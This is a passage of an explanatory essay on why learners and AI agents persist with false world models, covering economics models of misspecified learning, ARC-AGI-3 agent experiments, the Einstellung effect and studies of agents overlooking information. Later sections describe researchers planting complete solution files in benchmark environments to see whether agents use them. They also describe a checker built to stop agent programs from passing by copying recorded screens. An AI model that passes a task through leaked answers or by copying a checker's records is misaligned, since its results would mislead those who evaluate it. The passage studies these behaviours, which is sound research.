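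The instructor gives both kinds of feedback constantly, and more students would only make her wrong estimates more precise. In her records, first scores don't predict second scores at all, but she can't learn from this because every hypothesis she considers assumes that a student who starts a point higher will also finish a point higher. If she replaced this assumption with an adjustable number for how much of the extra point carries over, she would correctly learn that the number is zero and that feedback does nothing. An agent that only tunes the constants in its world model has the same problem, but an agent that can add a term to the formula can correct it.

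A wrong model can also keep an agent from settling on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and is slightly wrong about the range of possible demand. Whichever price he always charges, the demand estimate that best fits his data makes the other price look more profitable. The only equilibrium is to mix the two, charging 2 about 35 times out of 36. If an agent keeps reversing its decisions in a stable environment, its world model may have a fault of this kind.

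### Data that nobody looks at

Sometimes the evidence is freely available and the learner ignores it. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) gives the example of a patient deciding whether to buy a cold medicine. Suppose people recover quickly from 60% of colds, with or without the medicine. The patient is sure that the rate without it is 30% and wants to learn the rate with it, so she tracks only the colds she treats. She finds a rate of 60% and concludes that the medicine doubles her chances of a quick recovery. If a quick recovery is worth \$50 to her and the medicine costs \$10, she thinks she gets \$15 of benefit for each \$10 she spends, but she gets none.

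Her friends get colds and don't treat them, so she could easily learn the true recovery rate. She doesn't count their recoveries because she thinks she already knows what she would find. In their model, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues deliberately assume that people can observe the results of every option, including those they didn't choose, so any lasting error comes from inattention.

They also prove that someone who notices only what seems useful may never notice an event that her theory rules out, because she sees no point in distinguishing it from other events. The same can easily happen in code. A parser that sorts doors into open and shut has to record a half-open door as one or the other, so the agent doesn't see that it was half-open.

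People sometimes discover their errors through what Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call incidental learning, when data they collect for another purpose happen to contradict their theory. If the patient had been unsure about untreated colds, she would have kept track of them too and discovered her mistake. A man who keeps buying a useless cure for baldness may eventually notice that he still doesn't need shampoo. A useless cold cure never produces a similar surprise, because colds always go away.

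Theories that leave out something relevant survive more easily than theories that include something irrelevant. An agent whose parser keeps a useless number will see repeatedly that the number predicts nothing. If the parser drops a useful number, the agent has no record showing that the number would have helped.

An earlier version by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018) shows that every error has some environment in which it persists and does arbitrarily large harm, so we can't count on people noticing harmful mistakes. People are also less likely to learn incidentally when they can delegate a decision or make it by querying a database, because they then handle less of the data themselves. An agent does something similar when it calls a saved function instead of reading the screen.

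These results depend on the patient's certainty. If she gave the true recovery rate even a tiny chance of being right and paid attention to everything that might prove useful, she would eventually find her mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues accept this but point out that if paying attention took even a little effort, that could be enough to stop her.

### When an agent switches to a rival model

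The learners so far each have a single model. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, gives the agent a rival model as well and asks when it will switch. The agent chooses its actions using its current model and keeps comparing how well the two models account for the results. The comparison is a ratio called the Bayes factor:

$$\frac{P(\text{results so far} \mid \text{rival model})}{P(\text{results so far} \mid \text{current model})}.$$

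The agent switches when the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold above 1. Ba treats ordinary updating as learning within a paradigm and the switch as a paradigm shift.

Some false models can persist against every possible rival, including the true one. Ba proves that a model can do this exactly when it has a resting point where it perfectly predicts the results of the actions that look best under it. An agent that never considered any rival must also have a positive chance of reaching that point and staying there. In addition, the agent must start with firm beliefs close to that point. If it starts out less sure of the details, there is a rival it is certain to switch to.

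Extreme pessimism about the stock market meets this condition, but extreme optimism doesn't. The pessimist stays out of the market, earns the safe return she expected and sees nothing to contradict her. The optimist trades and gradually learns what the market is like. Strict and lenient move checkers differ in the same way.

The lever example shows why having the right rival model is not enough. In this case, the agent's current model is that E is broken, the rival is that E works, and the agent switches if the ratio passes 20. As long as the agent pulls only A to D, each result is equally likely under both models, so the ratio stays at 1. If the agent instead tries E, and the current model gives a broken lever a 0.1% chance of a payout, each blank pull multiplies the ratio by about 0.8 and a payout multiplies it by 200. After four blanks and a payout, the ratio is about 82, so the agent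 switches.

Ba finds that false models also survive much more easily when their only rivals are close variants from the same family, such as the same formula with slightly different numbers. *Which Misspecifications Persist* treats a paradigm as a finite list of assumptions and similarly finds that dropping one assumption completely can overturn an error that no small change would, although the agent may then overshoot the best action. It may therefore be worth having a coding agent occasionally delete a line from its world model and refit the rest, instead of only adjusting constants.

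An agent that compares too many rivals may instead abandon a true model. Ba shows that this can happen when the number of rivals is unlimited, because some rival will happen to fit the noise better. When the current model is true, the chance that a given rival ever passes a threshold of $\alpha$ by luck is at most $1/\alpha$, or 5% for a threshold of 20. An agent that writes 100 candidate programs would need a threshold of 2,000 to guarantee the same 5% limit across all of them, which would also make it slower to give up a false model.

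A later version, Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, adds that a simple false model with firm priors can outlast a complex true one. Such a model sounds a lot like a short program that an agent wrote early on and is confident in. But Ba's results concern idealized Bayesian learners, and language models may well follow evidence less consistently.

### Choosing experiments at random

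If a theory steers scientists away from the evidence against it, they might learn more by ignoring it when they choose experiments. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) tested this idea with simulated scientists. Each simulated world was a set of points grouped into 2, 10 or 30 clusters, and each point had 20 or 100 measurable properties. To run an experiment, a scientist fixed one property and measured the others (in some simulations, only half of them). A scientist's theory was a small neural network that had to compress the data into three or six numbers and reconstruct the data from those numbers. The scientists also shared observations or theories with each other.

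A scientist using the confirmation strategy ran new experiments close to an earlier result that her theory explained well. One using falsification worked close to a result that her theory explained badly, and one using disagreement worked close to a result on which her theory and a colleague's differed. One using novelty looked for points unlike any she had seen. All of these scientists started with ten random observations and made 10% of their later choices at random. Another group chose all its experiments at random.

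Dubova and colleagues ran 9,060 simulations and measured each theory's error twice, once on the data the simulated scientists had collected and once on a fair sample of the whole world. These are the estimated differences from random choice. Lower is better, and the units have no everyday meaning.

| Strategy | Error on own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
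| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Scientists who used their theories to choose experiments seemed to do better than those who chose at random, but they understood the world less well. They had collected a narrower set of data that was easier to explain. Dubova and colleagues also gave the scientists up to 100 random observations each so that they would have good theories before they began choosing, but this did not change the ranking.

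However, among groups that used the same strategy, those with a lower error on their own data also tended to have a lower error on the whole world. So if two versions of an agent explore the same way, the one whose world model fits its log better probably has the better model. The comparison could easily mislead if one version explores less than the other.

The simulations favored random choice in some respects. The final test used a fair sample of the world, which random choice comes closest to collecting. The theories were also too small to capture everything, so what they captured depended on which data they saw, much as the best fit does in Esponda and Pouzo's model. In the simulations, "falsification" meant staying near a known failure, whereas Karl Popper, who made falsification famous, wanted scientists to test bold predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Dubova and colleagues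 note that they judged every scientist on the whole world, which penalizes specialists. They also note that well-designed selective sampling can beat random sampling when the scientist's assumptions are right.

*How much should theories guide learning through experiments* (Jessica, 2022) raises a more basic problem, which is that researchers must decide what the set of possible experiments is before they can sample from it at random, and that decision already involves a theory. One commenter on the post argued that science seeks useful accuracy, even if that means giving up some useless accuracy. Dubova replied that she and her coauthors had expected falsification to perform best and could not find any setting in which a theory-guided strategy did. Another commenter recalled a dispute over whether Nash equilibrium, a central idea in game theory, predicts how people play. Believers kept choosing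 games in which it worked, and skeptics chose games in which it failed, until someone proposed testing it on randomly selected games.

The paper appeared in a journal in February 2026. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova thinks it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments. The case for choosing experiments at random is probably weaker for agents than in the simulations, where every experiment took one step. In a game where a door opens only after the player has fetched a key from another room, random moves would seldom open the door.

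### Alternatives nobody has thought of

An agent can compare its model only with rivals that somebody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have usually failed to think of the most important ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he starts from the fact that current theories fit the evidence better than any rival scientists have produced. He worries about rivals nobody has produced yet that would fit the same evidence equally well.

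Stanford takes unconceived alternatives seriously because of the history of science. Mechanics went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to modern physics, and at each stage the available evidence also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford claims that this pattern is typical of nearly every field, and that earlier scientists failed to think of the later theories rather than considering and rejecting them. He infers that today's theories probably have such alternatives too. He calls this argument a new induction over the history of science, and he accepts that the historical record can give it only fallible support.

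Many philosophers are unconvinced. Philip Kitcher, responding to a related worry about rivals that make identical predictions, wanted to see an actual rival before he gave up any confidence in a theory. Stanford appeals to history to try to give a reason for doubt without producing a rival. Other critics reply that later theories often keep the successful parts of earlier ones, so a theory can be largely right even if a better one replaces it. Agents often revise world models in code this way, rewriting one function and keeping the rest.

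The argument applies only partly to agents. Someone designed the game, so the true rule is usually simple enough to write down, and a language model's training data describes far more mechanisms than any one scientist has read about. But a loop that edits its own code can reach a program only through a series of accepted edits.

### What exposes a false rule

Accidents expose some false rules. A check may crash and let an action through, or an agent may start a session without loading its saved code. If the check on lever E fails once in 10,000 turns, a single agent waits 50,000 turns on average for a revealing payout. If 1,000 agents use the same check and pool their logs, the first such payout comes after about 50 turns each on average. This works only if their scaffolds log the result of an action the check should have blocked, rather than only repairing the check.

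Data that the rule doesn't affect can expose it without any accident. Suppose ten copies of the agent each start from scratch and try E twice. The chance that all ten get two blanks and block E is only about 1%, so at least one copy will almost certainly have seen a payout. But if the first copy hands its finished check to the other nine, the ten agents know no more about E than one does. They should therefore exchange raw results before they exchange code. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues similarly explain that a newcomer can help an organization by being less sure of the answers and so looking at data that the others ignore.

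A rival model helps if it makes a different prediction about an action the rule still allows. Suppose E has a display, and the rival model is that E works and the display counts up until the next payout. The agent can check the display without pulling the lever. Even if the models differ only about E, the rival gives the agent a reason to probe E.

Deliberate probing works best when the agent knows which rules to doubt. If it blocks 50 actions, uses 1% of its turns for probes, and divides those probes evenly among the blocked actions, the expected wait for E rises from 500 turns to 25,000. But some rules have more support than others. Two blank pulls are weak evidence against E, whereas the probability that a working E would produce 50 blanks in a row is only about 1 in 70,000. If the scaffold stores the number of failures behind each rule, the agent can first probe the rules with the fewest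 failures.

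## Whether writing a theory as a program traps the agent in it

Idealized learners can hold a false theory forever, but we can't infer from this how often real agents get stuck in theories they have written as code. The closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games that Rodionov's agents play. Several research groups have built agents that write a program for each game, and some have compared them with versions that keep their theories in another form.

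### The games and the current scores

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and a set of legal actions. It gets no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal, so it has to act to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones usually extend the earlier rules.

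The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed the level. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. Actions taken only to test a theory also count.

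ARC Prize has made 25 games public and keeps others semi-private or fully private to test agents on games they have not seen. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that scores are lower in the separate competition for open-source agents that run offline, which Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%.

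Memory accounts for much of the difference between scores. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6.

The newest models fail at these games too rarely for their results to show whether the programs they write trap them. Most of the useful comparisons therefore come from models released earlier in 2026, which failed often.

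### Four versions of one agent

Rodionov's first agent, from May 2026, scored 58.12% on the public games with GPT-5.5 and 41.29% with GPT-5.4. It modeled each game in code, checked the model, simplified it and planned with it, so Rodionov could not tell which of these steps helped.

For the July study, Rodionov built four versions of a simpler agent, each with one more requirement than the last: written notes (text), a lasting program, prompts to simplify it, and exact replay checks (verification). The simplification prompts told the agent to assume that the real rules were simpler than its program, to remove distinctions the evidence did not require, and not to "defend the current model". The agent could organize its code freely in the program version, while in the verification version it received fixed interfaces, templates and checking programs.

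Rodionov tested each version with two models at two levels of reasoning effort, and each combination played each of the 25 public games once from an empty workspace. These are the average scores:

| Model and effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
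| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

If writing a theory as a program usually trapped the agent, the program version should have done clearly worse than the text version. It scored lower in three of the four settings, but averaged only 1.8 points lower across all four. The per-game scores imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for this difference, so the true effect could be a loss of several points, zero or a small gain. Even the largest loss, 7.69 points for GPT-5.5 at high effort, is only about 1.4 of its own standard errors from zero.

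Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator diverted effort from solving the game. If so, writing the program could lower the score without narrowing what the agent considered.

An average could hide a trap that appears only in certain games. In the game vc33, the text version beat the program version in all four settings, most clearly with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort (69.06 against 21.95). But in ft09, the program version won all four times. Even if the two versions were equally good, we would expect one or two of the 25 games to show such a streak in each direction. Rodionov has published the programs the agents wrote, so someone could check whether those for vc33 left out a rule that the text notes contained.

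The verification version ranked first in every setting. Its average was 6.8 points above the text version's, with a standard error of about 3.6, so the advantage is likely but not certain. It also used roughly two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price. The fixed interfaces and templates came with the replay checks, so we can't attribute the advantage to the checks alone.

The simplification prompts helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Before the experiment, Rodionov had considered that repeated rewriting might damage an agent's half-formed theory.

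A better model mattered more than any of these choices. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 at the same effort raised every version's score by at least 17.6 points, while the best and worst versions in any one setting differed by at most 14.5 points.

Rodionov later ran updated text and verification versions with GPT-5.6. At extra-high effort, the text version scored 92.34 and the verification version scored 98.97. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels. The text version, which had only written notes, took 10,111 actions, while the verification version, which had a checked program, took 7,758, or 23% fewer. The human baselines total 17,135 actions. GPT-5.6 came out after the public games, so it may have seen some of them in training. The action counts also don't show whether the verification version explored less or just made fewer wasted moves.

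### What a replay check can refute

Rodionov's checking program replays every recorded attempt through the agent's model. The model passes if

$$\hat{T}(\hat{s}_t, a_t) \text{ produces the recorded screen at } t+1 \quad \text{for every recorded step } t,$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the agent's rule for how the game changes, $\hat{s}_t$ is the state it has calculated so far and $a_t$ is the recorded action. One wrong cell out of 4,096 is enough to fail.

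The check makes it hard for an agent to ignore an anomaly. It covers failed attempts and every level up to the current one, so the agent can't drop a level that doesn't fit its theory from the record. The agent's instructions also forbid loading recorded screens into the program, because a program that copied the record would always pass.

The agent may patch a screen it can't explain, but the checker then prints a warning, and the instructions describe every patch as a sign that the model still lacks something. The patches therefore serve as a list of unexplained results. But the check uses only the final screen after each action, so a program can pass without accounting for a clue in the animation.

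A program can pass the check and still be wrong about actions the agent has never tried. If the agent has never clicked a purple square, a program in which the click does nothing and one in which it opens a door can both pass. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so an agent that has clicked 40 of them has tried about 1% of the possible clicks.

Acting on a plan tests some of these predictions. If a plan includes clicking the purple square to open the door and the door stays shut, the agent learns something about the rules it needs. But an agent will never plan that click if its program models the square as doing nothing. An agent with only written notes could make the same mistake. Either agent's chance of finding the mistake depends on whether anything leads it to try actions that seem useless under its current theory.

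### Tunnel vision

Rodionov describes two severe failures, both in the verification version, as "tunnel vision". In one game, the agent with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.76 and left five levels unsolved. In the same setting, the text version scored 90.56 on that game and the simplification version scored 100. The verification version scored 47.62, 100 and 85.93 in its other settings, so the failure seems specific to that run.

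In another run, the agent took 1,008 actions to complete the first level of a game, compared with a human baseline of 61. Rodionov excluded this run from the results because a computer restart had interrupted the set of games it belonged to, and rerunning only the interrupted games might have replaced attempts at the hardest games with luckier ones.

These cases show that an agent can persist with a bad approach even when it has to check its program against every past screen, but they don't show that the program caused this. Text agents also failed badly at times. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the text version scored 5.68 on a game where the program version scored 71.43. To find the cause, someone would need to read the logs and see whether the agent kept trusting a false line of code or failed to think of the right idea.

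Rodionov then restored a prompt from the first agent that was meant to counter tunnel vision. If the agent lost a level after using more than 50 actions since the last such prompt on that level, the controller sent it a warning that it was probably missing something important. The agent then had to review its earlier attempts, look for evidence it had overlooked, form a new hypothesis and explain what it would do differently. An agent that wandered for hundreds of actions without losing would not have received the prompt.

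The score rose from 74.78 to 82.01, but Rodionov had also made the game client faster, and no run tested either change alone. More than two fifths of the rise came from the game that had scored 4.76, which went up to 82.49. A second run of that game would probably have scored higher even without the prompt. Scores on two other games fell by 20 and 49 points. We don't know whether the prompt works, but it is easy enough to use that it is worth testing properly.

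### Exploring where the categories fail

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that gets a similar push from its own records. The agent keeps written notes about each game and an executable program, and it also counts what has happened to each type of object after each action. The games have no randomness, so if the same action on the same type of object produces different effects, the agent's categories must be missing a distinction that matters.

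Suppose the agent has tried to move right ten times. The player moved six times and stayed put four times. The agent hasn't yet noticed that walls matter, so its table shows mixed results for one action. Once it adds the feature "wall to the right", the table shows that the player moved all six times there was no wall and stayed put all four times there was one.

To decide what to explore, the system takes the number of tries $n$ and the number $s$ that had the most common effect. It draws a random value from a distribution and gives the pair of object and action the priority

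$$1 - x, \qquad x \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+n-s).$$

The average priority is $(1+n-s)/(n+2)$, and the random draw plays the same role as in Thompson sampling.

| Object and action | Tries | Most common effect | Average priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the purple square | 0 | none yet | 50% |
| Move the player right | 10 | 6 | 42% |
| Move the player left | 10 | 10 | 8% |

The untested square therefore usually comes first, even if the agent's program predicts that clicking it will do nothing. The table draws attention to actions the agent would have no reason to plan based on its program.

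With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games, compared with 1.5% for the model alone. When Courtis and colleagues removed the table, the score fell to 58.2% and completed games fell from 20 to 12. The agent without the table still wrote programs and checked them by replay, but in some games it repeated similar sequences of actions and left other interactions untested.

Courtis and colleagues compared the two versions on the nine games where the number of completed levels differed. The full version discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced version 449. The full version's programs accounted for 99.9% of the effects it discovered and the reduced version's for 96.4%, so the reduced version explained most of what it found but found much less. Repeated sequences made up 14.4% of the reduced version's actions, compared with 6.0% of the full version's.

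The full version's lead in discovered effects is hard to interpret because that version also completed more levels in those games (60 against 27). Later levels contain new objects, so an agent that reaches them will see more effects. Per completed level, the reduced version discovered slightly more (16.6 against 15.3). The difference in repetition is also hard to interpret, since an agent that is stuck for another reason may repeat itself too. But removing only the table reduced the number of completed games, which is good evidence that guided exploration helps an agent get beyond its current program.

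Random exploration did not work as a substitute, although it did work in the one-step experiments that Dubova and colleagues simulated. When Courtis and colleagues had an agent sometimes act on objects at random, the random actions gave it too little useful evidence and often disrupted its plans.

OPINE-World is only partly self-built. The researchers designed the counting and the priorities, while the agent writes the code that finds objects on the screen and defines features such as "wall to the right". If that code misses an object, the object has no row in the table. The replay check may not reveal the omission, because it compares selected fields of the extracted objects. Rodionov's check compares whole screens.

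Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that a program can hold back the agent that wrote it. They gave agents the same record of one game and told them to organize their programs in different ways. Agents that had to put each object's rules inside that object's own class were the worst at predicting unseen events. Some of them had chosen the wrong object types while they were still uncertain, and the resulting programs took a lot of work to repair. Because the researchers imposed that structure and used only one game, the experiment doesn't show how often agents choose such a structure themselves. But it suggests that a program built around many early distinctions can be harder to correct than a loosely organized one.

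### How often agents correct a false belief

Scores can't show whether an agent believed something false during a game. To find such beliefs, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games and collected the published reasoning of AI agents on the same games. They then marked every point where a player accepted a conclusion that conflicted with the game's rules, and checked whether the player later corrected it.

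| Players | Completed games | False conclusions accepted | Later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 144 | 15 | 11 (73%) |
| AI agents | 119 | 593 | 451 (76%) |

The AI runs came from OPINE-World, Schema and VISTA. In Zeng and colleagues' Schema, the model writes each game as a program, tests the program and plans with it. VISTA stores visual experience that the model can look up later. Agents in these systems, which mostly relied on self-written programs, dropped about three quarters of the false beliefs they had accepted. If such programs usually locked agents into their first theory, we would expect far fewer corrections.

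The similar percentages don't show that people and agents are equally good at changing their minds. With 15 human cases, the true human rate could be from about 45% to 92%. Agents accepted about five false conclusions per game, while people accepted about one every ten games. But Liu and colleagues point out that agents write their claims down in notes and code, where errors are easy to find. People may have held many false beliefs that they never said aloud.

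A more serious problem is that all these figures come from completed games. Suppose 100 agents each accept a false rule that makes it impossible to win. Sixty eventually drop the rule and win, and the other forty never do. Counting only the winners gives a correction rate of 100%, although the true rate is 60%. This method leaves out the runs most likely to show an agent trapped in its theory. The human figures have the same bias, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who gave up or ran out of time.

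The three systems' runs include only six failures, and if each of those contained 20 false beliefs that the agent never corrected, the overall rate would still be 63%. But the published runs were already selected, so the bias for the AI agents may be larger than this suggests. Liu and colleagues chose VISTA runs that had completed the game. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which Schema had scored below 80, using a stronger model or more effort, and kept the better score. Twenty of the 50 Schema runs come from these second attempts, so at least 20 weak first attempts are missing. The logs of those attempts would be the best place to look for agents that never gave up a false program.

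The 142 false beliefs that agents never corrected can't have blocked every route to winning, since those agents still won. An agent has little reason to fix an error that doesn't get in its way, but the error could matter later if the agent reused its code in another game.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often an agent abandoned a correct belief. When GPT-6 Astra carried forward only its own notes, it abandoned correct beliefs about 55 of the 221 rules it had understood (25%). The rate was about 4% in Schema and OPINE-World, and 3% for Astra when the software preserved its reasoning. The systems' records differ too much for an exact comparison, but a lasting program probably helps an agent keep what it has learned. This persistence is dangerous when the agent's theory is false but useful when it is true, and agents in completed games had usually understood most of the rules.

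When acting to gain information, people explored something unfamiliar without a specific hypothesis 41% of the time, compared with 11% for agents. Both tested specific hypotheses about 49% of the time. The agents' information-seeking combined several purposes 36% of the time, which may include some open exploration. Even so, agents seem to rely more than people on ideas they already have when deciding what to try, so lacking the right idea hurts them more. We can't attribute this difference to the agents' code, because the study has no matching agents without it.

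### Code compared with text

When an agent runs its model to see what happens if it clicks a purple square, the code must return one result, even if the agent has no idea what will happen. In written notes, the agent can record that the square might open the door, might be decoration, or needs testing. Courtis and colleagues tested whether this matters by removing OPINE-World's written notes in five games. The agent then needed more actions, tokens and rounds of rewriting per level. Allowing comments in the code recovered part of the loss. The notes had kept rejected explanations, open questions and the evidence behind each rule, so the agent could see in a later session why a line of code was there and how much to trust it.

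On the other hand, an agent can test a program by running it against 300 recorded screens, which it can't do with a paragraph of text. A vague note such as "the enemy follows the player" is compatible with many delays and paths, so an observation that would refute a precise program may not refute the note. That may be why the programs in Rodionov's study did best when the agent had to check them. Writing code without checking it commits the agent to a theory without providing the main benefit, and the unchecked programs did no better than text.

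Text can also close off possibilities. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent that saved its confirmed rules, its reusable scripts and the hypotheses it had ruled out. If such an agent wrongly records that purple squares do nothing, it may avoid them just as an agent with a faulty program would. The boundary between text and programs isn't sharp either. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes used a compact algebraic shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3". When Astra had a sandbox for running code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat, for moving guards and for checking its predictions against what it observed. In that game, at least, its early program became part of a larger one.

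So there is little evidence that writing a theory as code traps an agent more than writing it in words. The more common danger in these games seems to be a theory in either form that fits everything the agent has seen and gives it no reason to look elsewhere. An agent can reduce that danger by keeping a list of what it hasn't tried, as OPINE-World does.

Self-written theories are also unusually easy to check in these games. The games have no randomness, every attempt at a level starts from the same state, and the software saves every screen. An agent analyzing noisy laboratory data couldn't require an exact match, so it could dismiss a real discrepancy as noise. Rodionov says the effects could differ in longer or noisier tasks, and outside these games, agents often fail to use contrary evidence.

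To test this directly, researchers could give copies of one agent the same false theory halfway through a game, as written notes for some and as a working program for others, and tell each copy that it wrote the theory itself. They could then count how many actions each copy takes before it first tries something that would be useless if the theory were true, and how many more before it gives the theory up.

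## How tools and past successes stop agents from checking

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent that writes an executable world model can compare each prediction with the next screen, so a false rule often shows up as a mismatch. Most software doesn't alert an agent to its mistakes this way. A calendar service may accept a request with an outdated field, ignore the field and report success. The agent finds the mistake only if it looks at what the calendar stored, and it is less likely to look when it has a convenient tool or a method that worked last time. Psychologists have known of a similar habit in people since the 1940s.

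### Water jars and chess positions

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it into the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100).

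After several problems that needed this method, Luchins gave people one with a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for instance, the long method works, but so does 23 − 3. Most people kept using the long method. Only the shortcut could solve the last problem, and many people said it had no solution. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* reports that people who saw only that last problem solved it quickly. When a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental attitude.

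Luchins believed that one practice problem had as much effect as many, but never tested this systematically. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave each of 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then solved two problems where both the practiced method and a shortcut worked, one that needed the shortcut, and two more where both worked.

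| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that needed it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the shortcut on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Each group had only about 14 students, so small differences between groups mean little, but the decline from left to right is clear. Practice also made students faster. They took 32 seconds on their final practice problem if it was their only one and 18 seconds if it was their fortieth. Seeing the old method fail helped students use the shortcut. Across all groups, 30% of students used it on both problems before they met the one that needed it, and 54% did so afterwards.

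Bilalić and colleagues found the effect in chess experts too. They asked players to find the quickest checkmate in a position that contained a five-move mate every good player knows and a less familiar three-move mate. All the players soon saw the familiar mate and said they were looking for a shorter one. Half of the International Masters and 18% of the Masters found it. None of the Candidate Masters did, though players at that level are three standard deviations better than the average player. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar mate no longer worked, all of these players found the shorter one.

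Weaker players saw only the changed position. Among those two standard deviations above average, 63% found the short mate, compared with 13% of those one standard deviation above and none of the average players. The familiar solution had therefore reduced the experts to roughly the level of players three standard deviations below them.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded chess players' eye movements. The players said they were searching for an alternative to the mate they had already found, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for that mate, without their realizing it.

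The effect is weaker when the familiar solution is plainly bad than when it still seems to work. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked players' eye movements in positions where the familiar move was either good but not the best, or a blunder. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere.

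### Solutions left in plain sight

An agent's log records every command it runs, so researchers can check what it looked at. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, they put a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, notes and calendars, they added a command to the help text and explained that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

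They then counted how often the solution appeared in an agent's output and how often the agent opened, ran or called it. The ranges cover three models.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6% |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw the AppWorld help text in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%. The model had room to improve, since it solved only about 40% of the original tasks.

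On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues also gave some agents only a command line and others a command line plus a file editor that Anthropic introduced and many coding agents now use. With the editor, agents solved more tasks in every setup, but those that came across the planted solution were less likely to use it. Use of discovered solutions fell by 14% to 48% even for one model that had never seen the editor during fine-tuning. Agents that opened the solution did so at about the same point with the editor (typically step 18) as without it (step 15), so the editor seems to have stopped some agents from looking at all rather than delaying them.

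Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a dedicated editor goes straight to editing, whereas an agent with only a command line has to read files to find its way around. If so, a tool can narrow what an agent notices without blocking anything. But the researchers supplied the editor, so this is only indirect evidence about tools that agents write for themselves. The editor also raised success on the original tasks, so an agent that judged its tools by their results would keep it.

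Some agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. The counts can't rule this out, but it is probably not the main reason. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it came across at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. The increase is easier to explain if the model often failed to think about what it saw. However, more effort made almost no difference on AppWorld.

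Training on a narrow set of tasks had much the same effect as the editor. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on successful AppWorld runs and another on more varied command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solutions planted. The copy trained on AppWorld succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but solved fewer tasks when given ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%). It also used the planted solutions less often. All the models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may well use such solutions more.

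### Tools that change without notice

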